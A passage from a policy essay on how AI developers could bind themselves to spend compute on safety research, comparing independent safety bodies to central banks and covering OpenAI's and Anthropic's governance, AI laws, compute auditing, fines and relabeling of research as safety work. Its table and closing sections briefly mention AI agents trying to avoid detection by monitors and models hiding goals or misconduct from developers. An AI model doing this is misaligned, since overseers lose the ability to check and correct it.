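Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, studied the banker's pay rather than the banker's tastes. In Walsh's one-period model, the best contract ties pay to actual inflation. Each point of surprise inflation is worth 2 in Barro and Gordon's formula, so charging the banker 2 per point of inflation cancels the temptation. Because the charge is the same for every point, it lowers average inflation without changing how the banker reacts to a shock.

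Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that a suitable inflation target can achieve the same result as Walsh's contract, and a better one than Rogoff's strict banker if unemployment does not persist from one period to the next. But Herrendorf and Lockwood's *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored* finds that a strict banker can still help when the terms of delegation can't cover every contingency. AI developers face that problem because nobody can list in advance everything that might happen at crunch time. They also lack a good measure to put in a contract. Statisticians can calculate inflation, but a bonus tied to the safety share would reward spending on safety research whether or not the research was any good.

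McCallum raised a deeper objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). If a government cannot commit itself, the problem applies to the government and its central bank together. The same government that wanted the inflation has to enforce the banker's contract. In *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence*, McCallum concluded that such contracts do not overcome the problem.

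Walsh (1995) wrote in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* that New Zealand had come closest to using a performance contract, but that nobody had really tested the system yet. Around that time, inflation rose above the agreed ceiling of 2%. The governor kept the job, and in December 1996 a new government agreed to a ceiling of 3%. That may have been sensible flexibility, but it is also what McCallum's argument would predict.

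The same objection applies to the developer. When an authority orders reallocation at a cost of 8, the developer loses 2 by complying, so it will dismiss the authority if doing so costs less than 2. If a stricter authority orders reallocation at a cost of 20, that threshold rises to 14, so a stricter authority needs stronger protection from dismissal. Delegation helps only if overruling the authority is harder than breaking the promise directly would have been. It often is, because overruling an authority takes time, attracts attention and may require other people's consent.

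### Do independent central banks deliver?

The best-known evidence comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. It scored each central bank's legal independence from 1 to 4 by averaging two existing indexes. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the highest scores, and about 8% in New Zealand and Spain, which had the lowest. Countries with independent central banks did not have slower growth or higher unemployment.

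A comparison of 16 countries can't show that independence caused the low inflation. Posen (1993), in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation*, argued that a strong financial industry opposed to inflation can produce both independence and low inflation. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) studied up to 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where inflation was more closely related to the turnover of central bank governors. Campillo and Miron (1997) found that legal independence explained little of the variation in inflation after they controlled for other differences between countries.

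There is also some doubt about the mechanism. If independence made promises of low inflation more believable, independent central banks should be able to bring inflation down with less damage to employment. Posen (1998) looked for this effect in 17 rich countries and did not find it. The reforms of the 1990s don't settle the question because they came so close together. Forder (2022), in *The fallacies of central bank independence*, describes an "extraordinarily rapid global revolution" that was practically over by the Bank of England Act of 1998. Inflation was falling in much of the world at the time, regardless of a country's central bank laws.

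The evidence is consistent with independence helping, but what the law says seems to matter less than whether the people in charge can keep their jobs and have powerful supporters. Turkey's president replaced the central bank's governor three times between 2019 and 2021 while pressing for lower interest rates, and inflation passed 80% in 2022.

### What a safety body would need

The independent body's members would need secure terms, and the executives they restrain should not control their appointment or removal. A full term for a governor of the US Federal Reserve is 14 years, which is longer than any president can serve.

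The body would also need its own information. An authority with *w* = 1.5 reallocates at any cost below 9, so executives who know that the cost is 8 could prevent reallocation by persuading it that the cost is 9.5. Embedded outside evaluators could supply an independent estimate, although their role is only to observe.

A central bank sets its interest rate itself. To have equivalent power, a safety body would need direct control of compute scheduling, the system that assigns chips to jobs. It might set a minimum quota for safety research that only it could lower. Without such control, it would have to ask the executives to move the compute, and the body exists because they may be tempted to break their promise.

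An independent body would also have to act quickly. OpenAI moved most of its Astra compute within a week, so a committee that met once a quarter could miss a whole reversal.

Finally, someone has to be able to overrule an independent body when it is badly wrong. A defined override is a kind of escape clause, and it should be slow and public. Under the Bank of England Act, the British Treasury can direct monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, but it must put its order before Parliament, and the order lasts at most three months.

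### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's former structure gave an independent body as much formal power as any AI developer has granted one. A nonprofit board controlled the company and had a duty to its mission. Most directors held no shares, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote.

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, writing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They clearly had the legal right to do so. But Mira Murati, their interim chief executive, supported Altman's return, and within three days they had replaced her with Emmett Shear. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and nearly all the staff threatened to quit. Employees also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days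 of the dismissal, OpenAI had agreed to reinstate Altman. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

One interpretation is that formal power matters little when staff and investors can leave. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but doing so would have left them governing a company with few staff and an angry supplier of computing power. In McCallum's terms, staff and investors could undo the delegation, and this would have harmed them less than accepting the decision.

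One possible explanation for Sam Altman's return to OpenAI days after the board fired him in 2023 is that the directors handled the firing badly. They gave Microsoft almost no notice, explained little to employees and had no successor ready whom the staff would accept. If they had published their evidence and planned better, they might have kept enough employees for the decision to stand.

Accounts also differ on whether the decision was about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for OpenAI's next board and concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later gave a different emphasis, saying that Altman had repeatedly withheld information and given the board inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's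 release from Twitter. If she is right, the board lacked good information as well as support.

The episode is strong evidence that legal authority is not enough. It is weaker evidence about an order to reallocate AI labor, which is a smaller step than firing a popular chief executive and might not provoke a walkout. A body that controls the models and chips may also have less to fear from resignations once AI systems do most of the research. But investors and cloud providers would keep their leverage and could still back a rival.

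### OpenAI's present structure

Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the for-profit company's directors. Under the conditions agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require measures to reduce risk, up to halting a release.

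Stopping a release is different from redirecting research, but the committee could gain some indirect influence over compute by refusing to release a model until the company had done particular safety work. That influence would be weakest over a model that the company kept for its own research. The Foundation and the company also began with nearly identical boards, so the company's directors were mostly supervising themselves.

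### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Trust has a more separate membership. Its power over a majority of the board seats comes from a special share, Class T, which has no economic value and carries no general vote on other stockholder matters, according to Anthropic's registration statement. The trustees are paid only for their time. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four current trustees and one vacancy. One of the four is Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and joined the Trust in July.

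Bernanke helped set interest rates directly as Fed chair, but as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust he can't set the share of AI research labor that goes to safety. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The 2026 registration statement goes further and denies the trustees any authority to manage daily operations or set strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The trustees can give advice and choose directors. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) has a similar division of roles, with the company assessing its own progress and the Trust adding a closing commentary.

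Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can block important decisions under rules that Anthropic has not disclosed. The public documents establish a narrower power. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the company must notify the Trust before taking certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could then ask their directors to oppose the action.

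A reallocation would therefore require the trustees to persuade or replace the directors they elected, those directors to outvote the others, and the chief executive to carry out the order. Directors appointed by the Trust became a majority of the board in April 2026, but one resigned in May. In early October the Trust had still not filled the seat, so its appointees were only three of the six sitting directors. Under the rules before the share offering, the chief executive broke ties.

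The Trust's other weakness is that stockholders can override it. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that large enough supermajorities could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The blog AI Lab Watch objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the company had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The registration statement gives Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1% of the general vote, and Mowshowitz concludes from it that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Executives and employees defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 by threatening to leave, which they would not need to do at Anthropic.

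The table compares the three arrangements with the list of requirements.

| Requirement | OpenAI's board, November 2023 | OpenAI's Foundation and safety committee | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure members | Directors chose their own successors, but three left under pressure | The Foundation is separate in law but began with nearly the same directors as the company | Trustees elect their successors in consultation with the company; terms last one year |
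| Own information | Relied heavily on executives | The committee reviews safety processes | Advance notice of certain major actions |
| Control of compute | None directly; could instruct or replace the chief executive | None directly; the committee can halt releases | None; elects directors who can instruct the chief executive |
| Speed | Removed the chief executive in a day | Can act on a release; no published procedure for reallocating research | Has to work through the board |
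| Defined override | None; staff and investors forced a reversal | None published for a research decision | Founders and employees together, by Mowshowitz's reading |

None of these bodies has a published power to move research compute directly. A company's board can order its executives to move it, and the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust can each influence who sits on their own company's board. They can use this influence to press for a reallocation, but the executives would still control the chips when the board gave the order.

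### Capture

An independent body can keep all its powers and still gradually come to see things as the company does. In the running example, if the authority's weight falls from 1.5 to 1.3, it values reallocation at 7.8, which is less than the cost of 8, so it no longer orders reallocation.

In August 2026, the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of the job influenced his work as a trustee. But other trustees now know that such a move is possible, and any who hope to make one have a reason to avoid a fight with the people who could offer them a job. A rule that trustees may not work for the company for several years after leaving would remove this incentive. Longer, nonrenewable terms would also help, since trustees would not need their colleagues' votes to stay.

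Capture can also happen without personal reward. ABC News quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell on the "echo chambers" of Silicon Valley, where people sincerely believe their work is for humanity's good. Trustees who get most of their information from Anthropic's leaders may come to share their view of how dangerous it is to fall behind. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members' expertise in global health, national security, economics and physics may not equip them to challenge the company's researchers about alignment.

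### Leaving the decision with executives

Executives know more than any outside body about what their models can do, which experiments are promising and how close their rivals are. They can also change course within hours. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei has defended Anthropic's looser safety commitments as necessary for flexibility. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's registration statement describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

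That is close to Rogoff's remedy, with the founders as the people who care more. If their own *w* is above 1.33, they will reallocate at a cost of 8 and nobody needs to overrule them. McCallum also argued that a central bank that can't commit itself need not give in to temptation, because it can see that giving in every time makes everyone worse off. The same could be true of a company's leaders, but the argument is weaker for a decision they may face only once. Relying on the founders also requires outsiders to know their *w*, which outsiders can't observe, and the founders own many shares.

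Executives' better knowledge is a good reason to let them choose the safety projects and propose a different safety share if the evidence changes. But it does little to justify giving them the final decision on that share, because time inconsistency doesn't come from ignorance.

Setting a target can be separated from carrying it out. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England sets the interest rate needed to meet it. A developer could choose its safety share in advance, let its executives choose the projects, and give an independent body sole power over the minimum compute quota at crunch time. The body would need access to the scheduling system and a few engineers of its own, a modest requirement for a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on compute.

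## Can governments and outside auditors enforce the promise?

A developer may later find a way around an independent body it set up to enforce its promise, but it can't repeal a law. A government can make the promise a legal duty and impose the same duty on rivals, which reduces the pressure to break it. To enforce the duty, the government has to state what developers must do, check whether they do it, and punish breaches heavily enough to outweigh what developers gain from them.

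### Stating the duty

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed minimum shares of compute for serving outside customers and for published safety research. In its main example, each frontier developer would use at least 70% of its compute for customers and at least 25% for the safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. A developer starting from the split in Gan's scenario (50% capability, 5% safety, 45% customers) would have to cut its capability share from 50% to 5%. Under Gan's square-root rule, its capability research would continue at about 32% of the previous pace. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would also advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which raises the figure to about 45%.

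The customer minimum keeps racing labs from taking the extra compute from customers, as they did in Gan's model when only the safety share had a minimum. It works only if serving customers isn't a form of research, so companies would also agree not to train on customers' data or buy data generated by outside AI systems.

The proposal would first require companies to use at least about 5% of all their compute for safety research. That minimum is low enough to do little harm even if companies in effect used all of that compute for capability research. Regulators would adjust the publication rules until the research was producing real safety progress, then raise the minimum to something like 25%. Anthropic's safety work in July may have used about 4.4% of all its compute, so the initial minimum would be only slightly higher, though only published work would count toward it.

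Amodei published a different outline for federal legislation on November 30. It has five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes:

- Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties test models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
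- Companies wait before they use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

None of the five sets a fixed share for safety work. The thresholds would give developers a reason to fund safety research, but each developer would decide how much to spend. The waiting period does redirect some automated research labor. For the newest model's first 14 days, the version Anthropic has voluntarily adopted allows the model to do safety and security research but not to help make future models more capable. Capability researchers can still use older models during that time.

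Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). If a developer finished a new model every three months, a wait that long would keep each model out of capability research for at least two thirds of its time as the newest. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he recommended. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". With competitors that close, a company might sincerely want a rule for everyone that it would not follow alone.

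A report by the think tank IFP proposes a policy more like a reallocation pledge. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff into serving customers, developing new applications or making further automation safer. The report leaves the thresholds and amounts to later analysis.

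### What the law requires now

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that both laws require developers to publish reports on their frontier models and a safety framework that explains how they evaluate catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

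SB 53 could help a developer that wants to bind itself, because California can penalize a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. A reallocation pledge in that framework would arguably become a legal duty. But the developer could rewrite the framework if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. That is enough time to move most of its compute before the public hears about the change.

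The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not regulate how a company divides its compute.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed one that would require risk reports at least every six months and an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the company, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing program. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

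None of these laws or bills sets a minimum share of compute, money or labor for safety research. If a developer broke a reallocation pledge today, a regulator could act only if the developer had also broken another rule, such as the duty to follow its own framework or a general law against false statements.

### Observing performance

A government that did set a share would need to know how each company used its chips. Larsen and Dean describe how a company could produce that information and how an auditor could check it.

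The company first records every job that runs on its chips, including the hours used, the type of chip and who was responsible. For a research job, the record includes the code, the data and links to any jobs or AI agents that the job started. For customer service, it includes which model answered, how much text the model processed and whether the company later trained on the exchange. The company also keeps a transcript unless the customer has arranged otherwise.

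The company then converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. Suppose safety research gets 250 hours on old chips and everything else gets 750 hours on new chips that are four times as powerful. Safety research has 25% of the hours but only about 8% of the computing power (250 ÷ 3,250).

Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs. They count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also helps safety. In a sample result for a company that is not slowing down, capability research takes 64% of all compute. Serving customers takes 21%, including 2% that the company also trains on. Another 4% runs the systems that watch for misuse, 7% is idle, and the remaining 4% goes to research that does little for capabilities. A regulator enforcing a safety share would look mainly at that last 4%.

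Every two weeks, the company would publish its totals, its methods and an estimate of the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as something other than capability research, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to appear. If 5% of the compute in this category were actually capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project about 79% of the time, and two consecutive reports together would include one about 95% of the time. A reader would still have to recognize the mistake from the description.

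Finally, an outside auditor checks the figures. Larsen and Dean consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even then, but nobody has yet run such a system.

If the error is 6% of all compute, a company that reports a safety share of 25% might have spent only 19%. A regulator would have to require a reported share of 31% to be sure of 25%. That error would exceed Anthropic's entire safety share in July. Auditors could therefore confirm a large reallocation much more reliably than a small one, which is a reason to make the pledged share large.

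### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside the company can read internal messages and talk to researchers to learn why the company changed course and what its staff think of the safety work, which compute records don't show. In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, and in November he wrote that embedded evaluators had begun work.

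For a report on risks at several companies, METR could get answers to broad questions and have tests run, according to the AI Futures Project. At Anthropic, it received close to an employee's access to company systems. Neither arrangement is a continuous audit of how a company divides its compute.

Amodei's plan lets evaluators publish their findings with limited redactions, although Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence in METR's assessment. Redactions matter less for a compute pledge than for a judgment about danger. An auditor with access to all the records could publish only whether safety's share of compute was at least 25%, which would reveal no technical secrets but would require the public to trust the auditor.

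The AI Futures Project adds that AI systems could do some of the auditing. A company could let an AI auditor inspect its secrets, then shut it down and erase its memory. That would protect the secrets, but regulators would need to know that the auditor was reliable and that the company had not tampered with it.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks. *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 and based on a CNBC report, cites an objection from Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law expert at the University of Wyoming, that AI evaluators can only investigate and report. Bank regulators can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases they can close it. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, said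 that evaluators can ensure a company fully understands a risk when it makes a decision but cannot veto the decision.

Hill also thinks that evaluators whom a company chooses, and whose conclusions it may ignore, look much like an internal compliance department. Anthropic's June proposal addresses part of this objection with a rating and assignment system that matches evaluators with companies, so that no company could shop for the most lenient one. The second of Amodei's five principles would supply the missing veto. Hill noted that bank regulators with such powers have still failed to prevent major collapses, and critics often accuse them of being too close to the banks.

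The government needs expert staff of its own to act on what evaluators find. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models. At its May 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic took in $84 million about every 16 hours.

### Punishing a breach

Like a bond, a fine deters a developer only if its size multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain from the breach. Suppose the amounts in the running example are billions of dollars, so the developer gains $2 billion by breaking its promise. With a 50% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $4 billion, but if better auditing raises that chance to 90%, a fine of about $2.2 billion is enough.

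No current law imposes a fine for missing a safety share. The table compares the maximum fines for breaking existing AI rules with the $4 billion needed.

| Law | Maximum fine | What it would take to reach $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 4,000 violations |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | More than 1,300 violations |
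| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater | Annual revenue of about $133 billion |

A developer could commit in its California framework to devote a set share of its AI research labor to safety each month, then miss that target every month for three years. Even if each month counted as a separate violation, the fines would total at most $36 million, less than 1% of the $4 billion needed for deterrence. The Senate's 2025 bill would set a minimum fine of $1 million a day, and at that rate the fines would take nearly 11 years to reach $4 billion.

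The maximum European penalty is large enough to matter. It would be about $1.4 billion for a company with a full year's revenue of $47 billion, the annual rate Anthropic had reached in May. But that is less than the $2 billion gain, so the penalty would not be enough to deter a violation even if detection were certain.

These maximums were not designed for this purpose, and a legislature could set higher ones. But a fixed fine, like a fixed bond, would become too small if the gain from breaking the promise grew tenfold by crunch time. A better rule would tie the fine to the value of the missing compute. For example, a company that spends about $70 billion a year on compute, close to Anthropic's commitments, might withhold 10% of its compute from safety research for a year. The missing compute would have cost about $7 billion, so with a 50% chance of detection, the fine should exceed $14 billion.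 It might need to be higher still, because a developer in a close race could value the compute at more than its price.

A very large fine would also be dangerous if the measurements were poor, because an error of 6% of all compute could cost a company billions over a shortfall that never happened. The fine should therefore be small for a narrow miss and rise with the size of the shortfall.

Regulators can also punish a breach by delaying a product. If a blocked release cost the developer $1 billion a month, a block of a little over four months would deter a breach as much as a $4 billion fine. Unlike a fine, a block also allows time for the missing research. Blocks work best on products for customers. To stop a developer from using a model internally, the regulator would need the power over internal training that Amodei proposes, and auditors who could check whether the developer obeyed.

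### When the government changes its mind

Governments can be time-inconsistent too, as Wyoming was when it let a coal company keep mining without a valid bond. Once a developer has broken its promise, a heavy fine may only weaken a company that the government wants to succeed.

Companies can anticipate this leniency. If the government detects half of all breaches and punishes only half of those it detects, the developer has a one-in-four chance of paying the fine. The fine must then exceed $8 billion, instead of $4 billion, to deter it.

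Foreign competition gives a government an especially good reason not to enforce the rule. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States and would need about a year to catch up if American progress halted. It suggests that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. This exception may be sensible, but developers would know about it from the start, and any company that wanted the rule lifted would have a reason to exaggerate how close China was.

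Lobbying can weaken rules before they take effect. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The technology industry opposed the bill, and the version the governor agreed to sign that December cut both figures by 90%. Most of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules by up to 16 months. It argued that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. That may be a good reason for delay, but companies that oppose a rule have little incentive to help finish the standards it depends on.

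Political priorities can change within weeks. Parekh reports that in September 2026 leading AI executives endorsed Amodei's first essay within hours, and that Washington then called the idea a hoax. The voluntary White House accord followed on September 29. Basu summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, as Parekh (2026) noted in a second post. A company deciding today how much to invest in compliance cannot know which of these positions will prevail at crunch time.

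A new administration can undo a rule, just as new leadership can undo a company's promise. A law with a 20% chance of repeal each year would have about a 41% chance of lasting four years.

Several enforcers are harder to win over than one. If federal, state and European regulators each had an independent 50% chance of acting on a breach, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one would act. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that a federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed. But the regulators' decisions would not be fully independent, because fear of China could influence every American regulator.

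A simple rule also leaves less room for favoritism. The AI Futures Project points out that minimum shares would apply equally to every frontier company, while judgments about risk could let a hostile government single one out. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a breach of a minimum share, but outsiders would find that easier to prove. The group recommends trying a safety minimum of 5% to 20% now, partly because a government that plans to wait for a more dangerous stage might change its mind before then.

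### Which promises can a government keep?

A government may also promise more than it can deliver. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines two promises a government might make together. A risk ceiling limits the danger of catastrophe in any month. A development deadline sets the latest date at which each new level of capability may arrive, so that a foreign rival cannot take the lead. The government has to make both promises before it knows how productive safety research will be.

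In Gan's scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research therefore has to halve the danger

log₂(57) ≈ 5.8 times.

If the developer put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17 months. If the research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take at least 34 months, longer than the 30-month deadline. If productivity is below 57% of the assumed level, the developer cannot keep both promises under any rule.

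One plan would keep both promises if productivity were at least 69% of that level. The developer would use all its compute for safety research for the first year. By the end of that year, its total compute would have quadrupled, so it could repeat the original capability research with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. The rest would go to safety research. This plan would leave customers with no service for 30 months, and it seems unlikely that any government would hold to it. If productivity were between 57% and 69% of that level, Gan's results don't establish whether both promises could be kept.

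Customers lose less under the plan if the government can be confident that safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes. The developer would then spend 7.5 months on safety research alone before serving customers again. Customers would lose about 4% of the value of five years of service, but about half the value of the first two years. These figures depend on assumptions about danger and productivity, but they show why a government should learn more about safety research before it promises both a ceiling and a deadline.

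If research is only half as productive as expected, one rule that slows development just enough to respect the ceiling delays it by 25 months, more than twice the delay the deadline allows. The government would then have to give up either the ceiling or the deadline. Developers that expected it to give up the ceiling would have less reason to prepare for that limit, much as people build on a flood plain when they expect the government to protect them later.

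Minimum shares of compute avoid this conflict because they fix how fast development proceeds, whatever safety research achieves. The government can keep that promise without knowing how productive the research is, but how much danger would remain is uncertain. Across ten sets of assumptions about safety research, Gan's minimum shares lowered the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. If safety research accomplished nothing, the shares would raise that chance by 5.4 points, because slower development would leave dangerous models in use for longer.

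## Can a developer keep the promise in name by relabeling its research?

If a law or pledge sets a minimum safety share, someone has to decide which research counts as safety research. A developer can meet the minimum by moving compute, or meet it on paper by relabeling capability or product work as safety research. In the running example, a shift half as large as promised costs the developer 3 and lowers its losses by 4. If it makes that smaller shift and covers the gap by relabeling, it gets 4 + 4 − 3 = 5, compared with 2 for keeping the promise in full. A penalty for breaking the promise deters this only if someone notices the relabeling.

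### Work that serves both purposes

Much research makes a model both safer and more useful. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) contrasts AI with ordinary computing, where it is easier to tell a faster system from a more secure one. A more capable AI system causes fewer random accidents but can do more harm if misused. The paper proposes counting work as safety research only if it improves safety more than it improves a model's other properties. The table applies this test to six kinds of work.

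| Work | More like safety research if it... | More like capability or product work if it... |
|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | Keeps a model to people's intentions on tasks they can't check | Produces answers that customers like better |
| Interpretability | Looks for hidden goals or signs of deception | Finds ways to make training cheaper |
| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous behavior | Scores ordinary skills to guide the next training run |
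| Monitoring | Develops ways to catch an agent that is trying to avoid detection | Runs existing monitors so that the company can use more agents |
| Misuse filters | Develops new ways to block dangerous requests | Runs existing filters on a product |
| Reliability | Prevents rare failures with severe consequences | Reduces everyday mistakes |

In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. People prefer honest and harmless answers, but also answers from a smarter model, so the same training can improve both safety and capability.

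Interpretability research is harder to classify in advance as safety or capabilities work. Researchers looking for a model's hidden goal may discover which parts of the model waste compute, and nobody can stop the company from using that discovery.

One measurement can also have two uses. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers it as a basis for limits on AI progress and also calls it an excellent research tool, because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be.

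Whether monitoring and misuse filters count as safety research depends largely on whether the company is inventing a method or running one. Running one can take a lot of compute. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs roughly 20% as much compute as the monitored models use. If a company counts that compute as safety research, its safety share will rise whenever it uses more agents, even if its researchers learn nothing new.

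### What the published 6% leaves out

Anthropic's figure of 6% of research compute uses a strict definition of safety research. IT之家 reports that Anthropic called the figure a conservative estimate because it excludes work that improves both capabilities and safety, and separate compute for safety classifiers (models that screen for harmful use). Relabeling is therefore unlikely to have inflated the figure. But a company that starts with a strict definition can later report a large increase just by loosening it.

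The company in Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure puts 64% of its total compute into capability research, 4% into other research and 4% into misuse classifiers. The last row of the next table adds the assumption that a tenth of the capability research also improves safety.

| What the company counts as safety research | Share of research compute |
|---|---|
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4 ÷ 68 ≈ 6% |
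| The same, plus misuse classifiers | 8 ÷ 72 ≈ 11% |
| The same, plus a tenth of capability research | 14.4 ÷ 72 = 20% |

The company more than triples its reported safety share by switching definitions, without reallocating any chips. Each of the three definitions is defensible, so switching between them matters more than which one the company chooses. A developer should fix the definition when it makes the pledge and recalculate its old figures if it later adopts another.

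A published figure can leave readers unsure what it measures. EconoTimes describes Anthropic's 12% figure for one week in July as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research, while IT之家 describes it as safety's share of AI-driven research. A promise to double "the 12%" would mean a larger role for AI if EconoTimes is right, and more safety work if IT之家 is right.

### Meeting the target without making the change

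Suppose a developer spends 6% of its research compute on safety and promises to raise this to 50%. When the promise comes due, it reports 50%, but 20 of those percentage points are existing reliability work and human-feedback training relabeled as safety. By the original definition, its safety share is 30%, so the increase is 24 points instead of 44.

The relabeling also weakens the slowdown. If all other research is capability research, its share has fallen from 94% to 70%, whereas honestly devoting 50% to safety would have cut it to 50%. By Gan's square-root rule, capability research continues at about 86% of its previous pace instead of 73%.

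A developer can also raise its reported safety share by leaving some work out of the total. Suppose it has 100 units of research compute and uses 40 for the final training of new models and 10 for safety. Its safety share is 10%. If it excludes final training as "production" rather than research, the share rises to 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%.

The baseline matters when a developer promises to multiply the share of its research labor that goes to safety. If that share averages 8% over a year but falls to 6% in one quiet week, doubling it means reaching 16% if the baseline is the yearly average, but only 12% if the baseline is that week.

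A developer can also label its research accurately but still choose safety projects for their commercial value. It might spend most of its safety compute on stopping embarrassing outputs that business customers complain about, and very little on finding out whether a model would hide misconduct from its developers. Those outputs are a real problem, but the company would probably have worked on them anyway, so the promise would have added little.

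Relabeling does not require conscious deceit. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", in which people treat research as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. They also describe companies presenting capability gains as safety progress for public relations, and researchers framing their work to appeal to funders. A scientist who believes that all good AI research makes the world safer can do any of these things sincerely.

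Small, generous judgments about borderline projects can also inflate the safety share. Suppose these projects use 30% of research compute. Counting half of that compute as safety adds 15 percentage points to the share, while giving colleagues the benefit of the doubt and counting 80% adds 24. No single decision looks wrong, and reviewers will face the most pressure to be generous at crunch time, when the developer would give up the most by actually moving compute to safety.

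### Tax breaks and earmarked money

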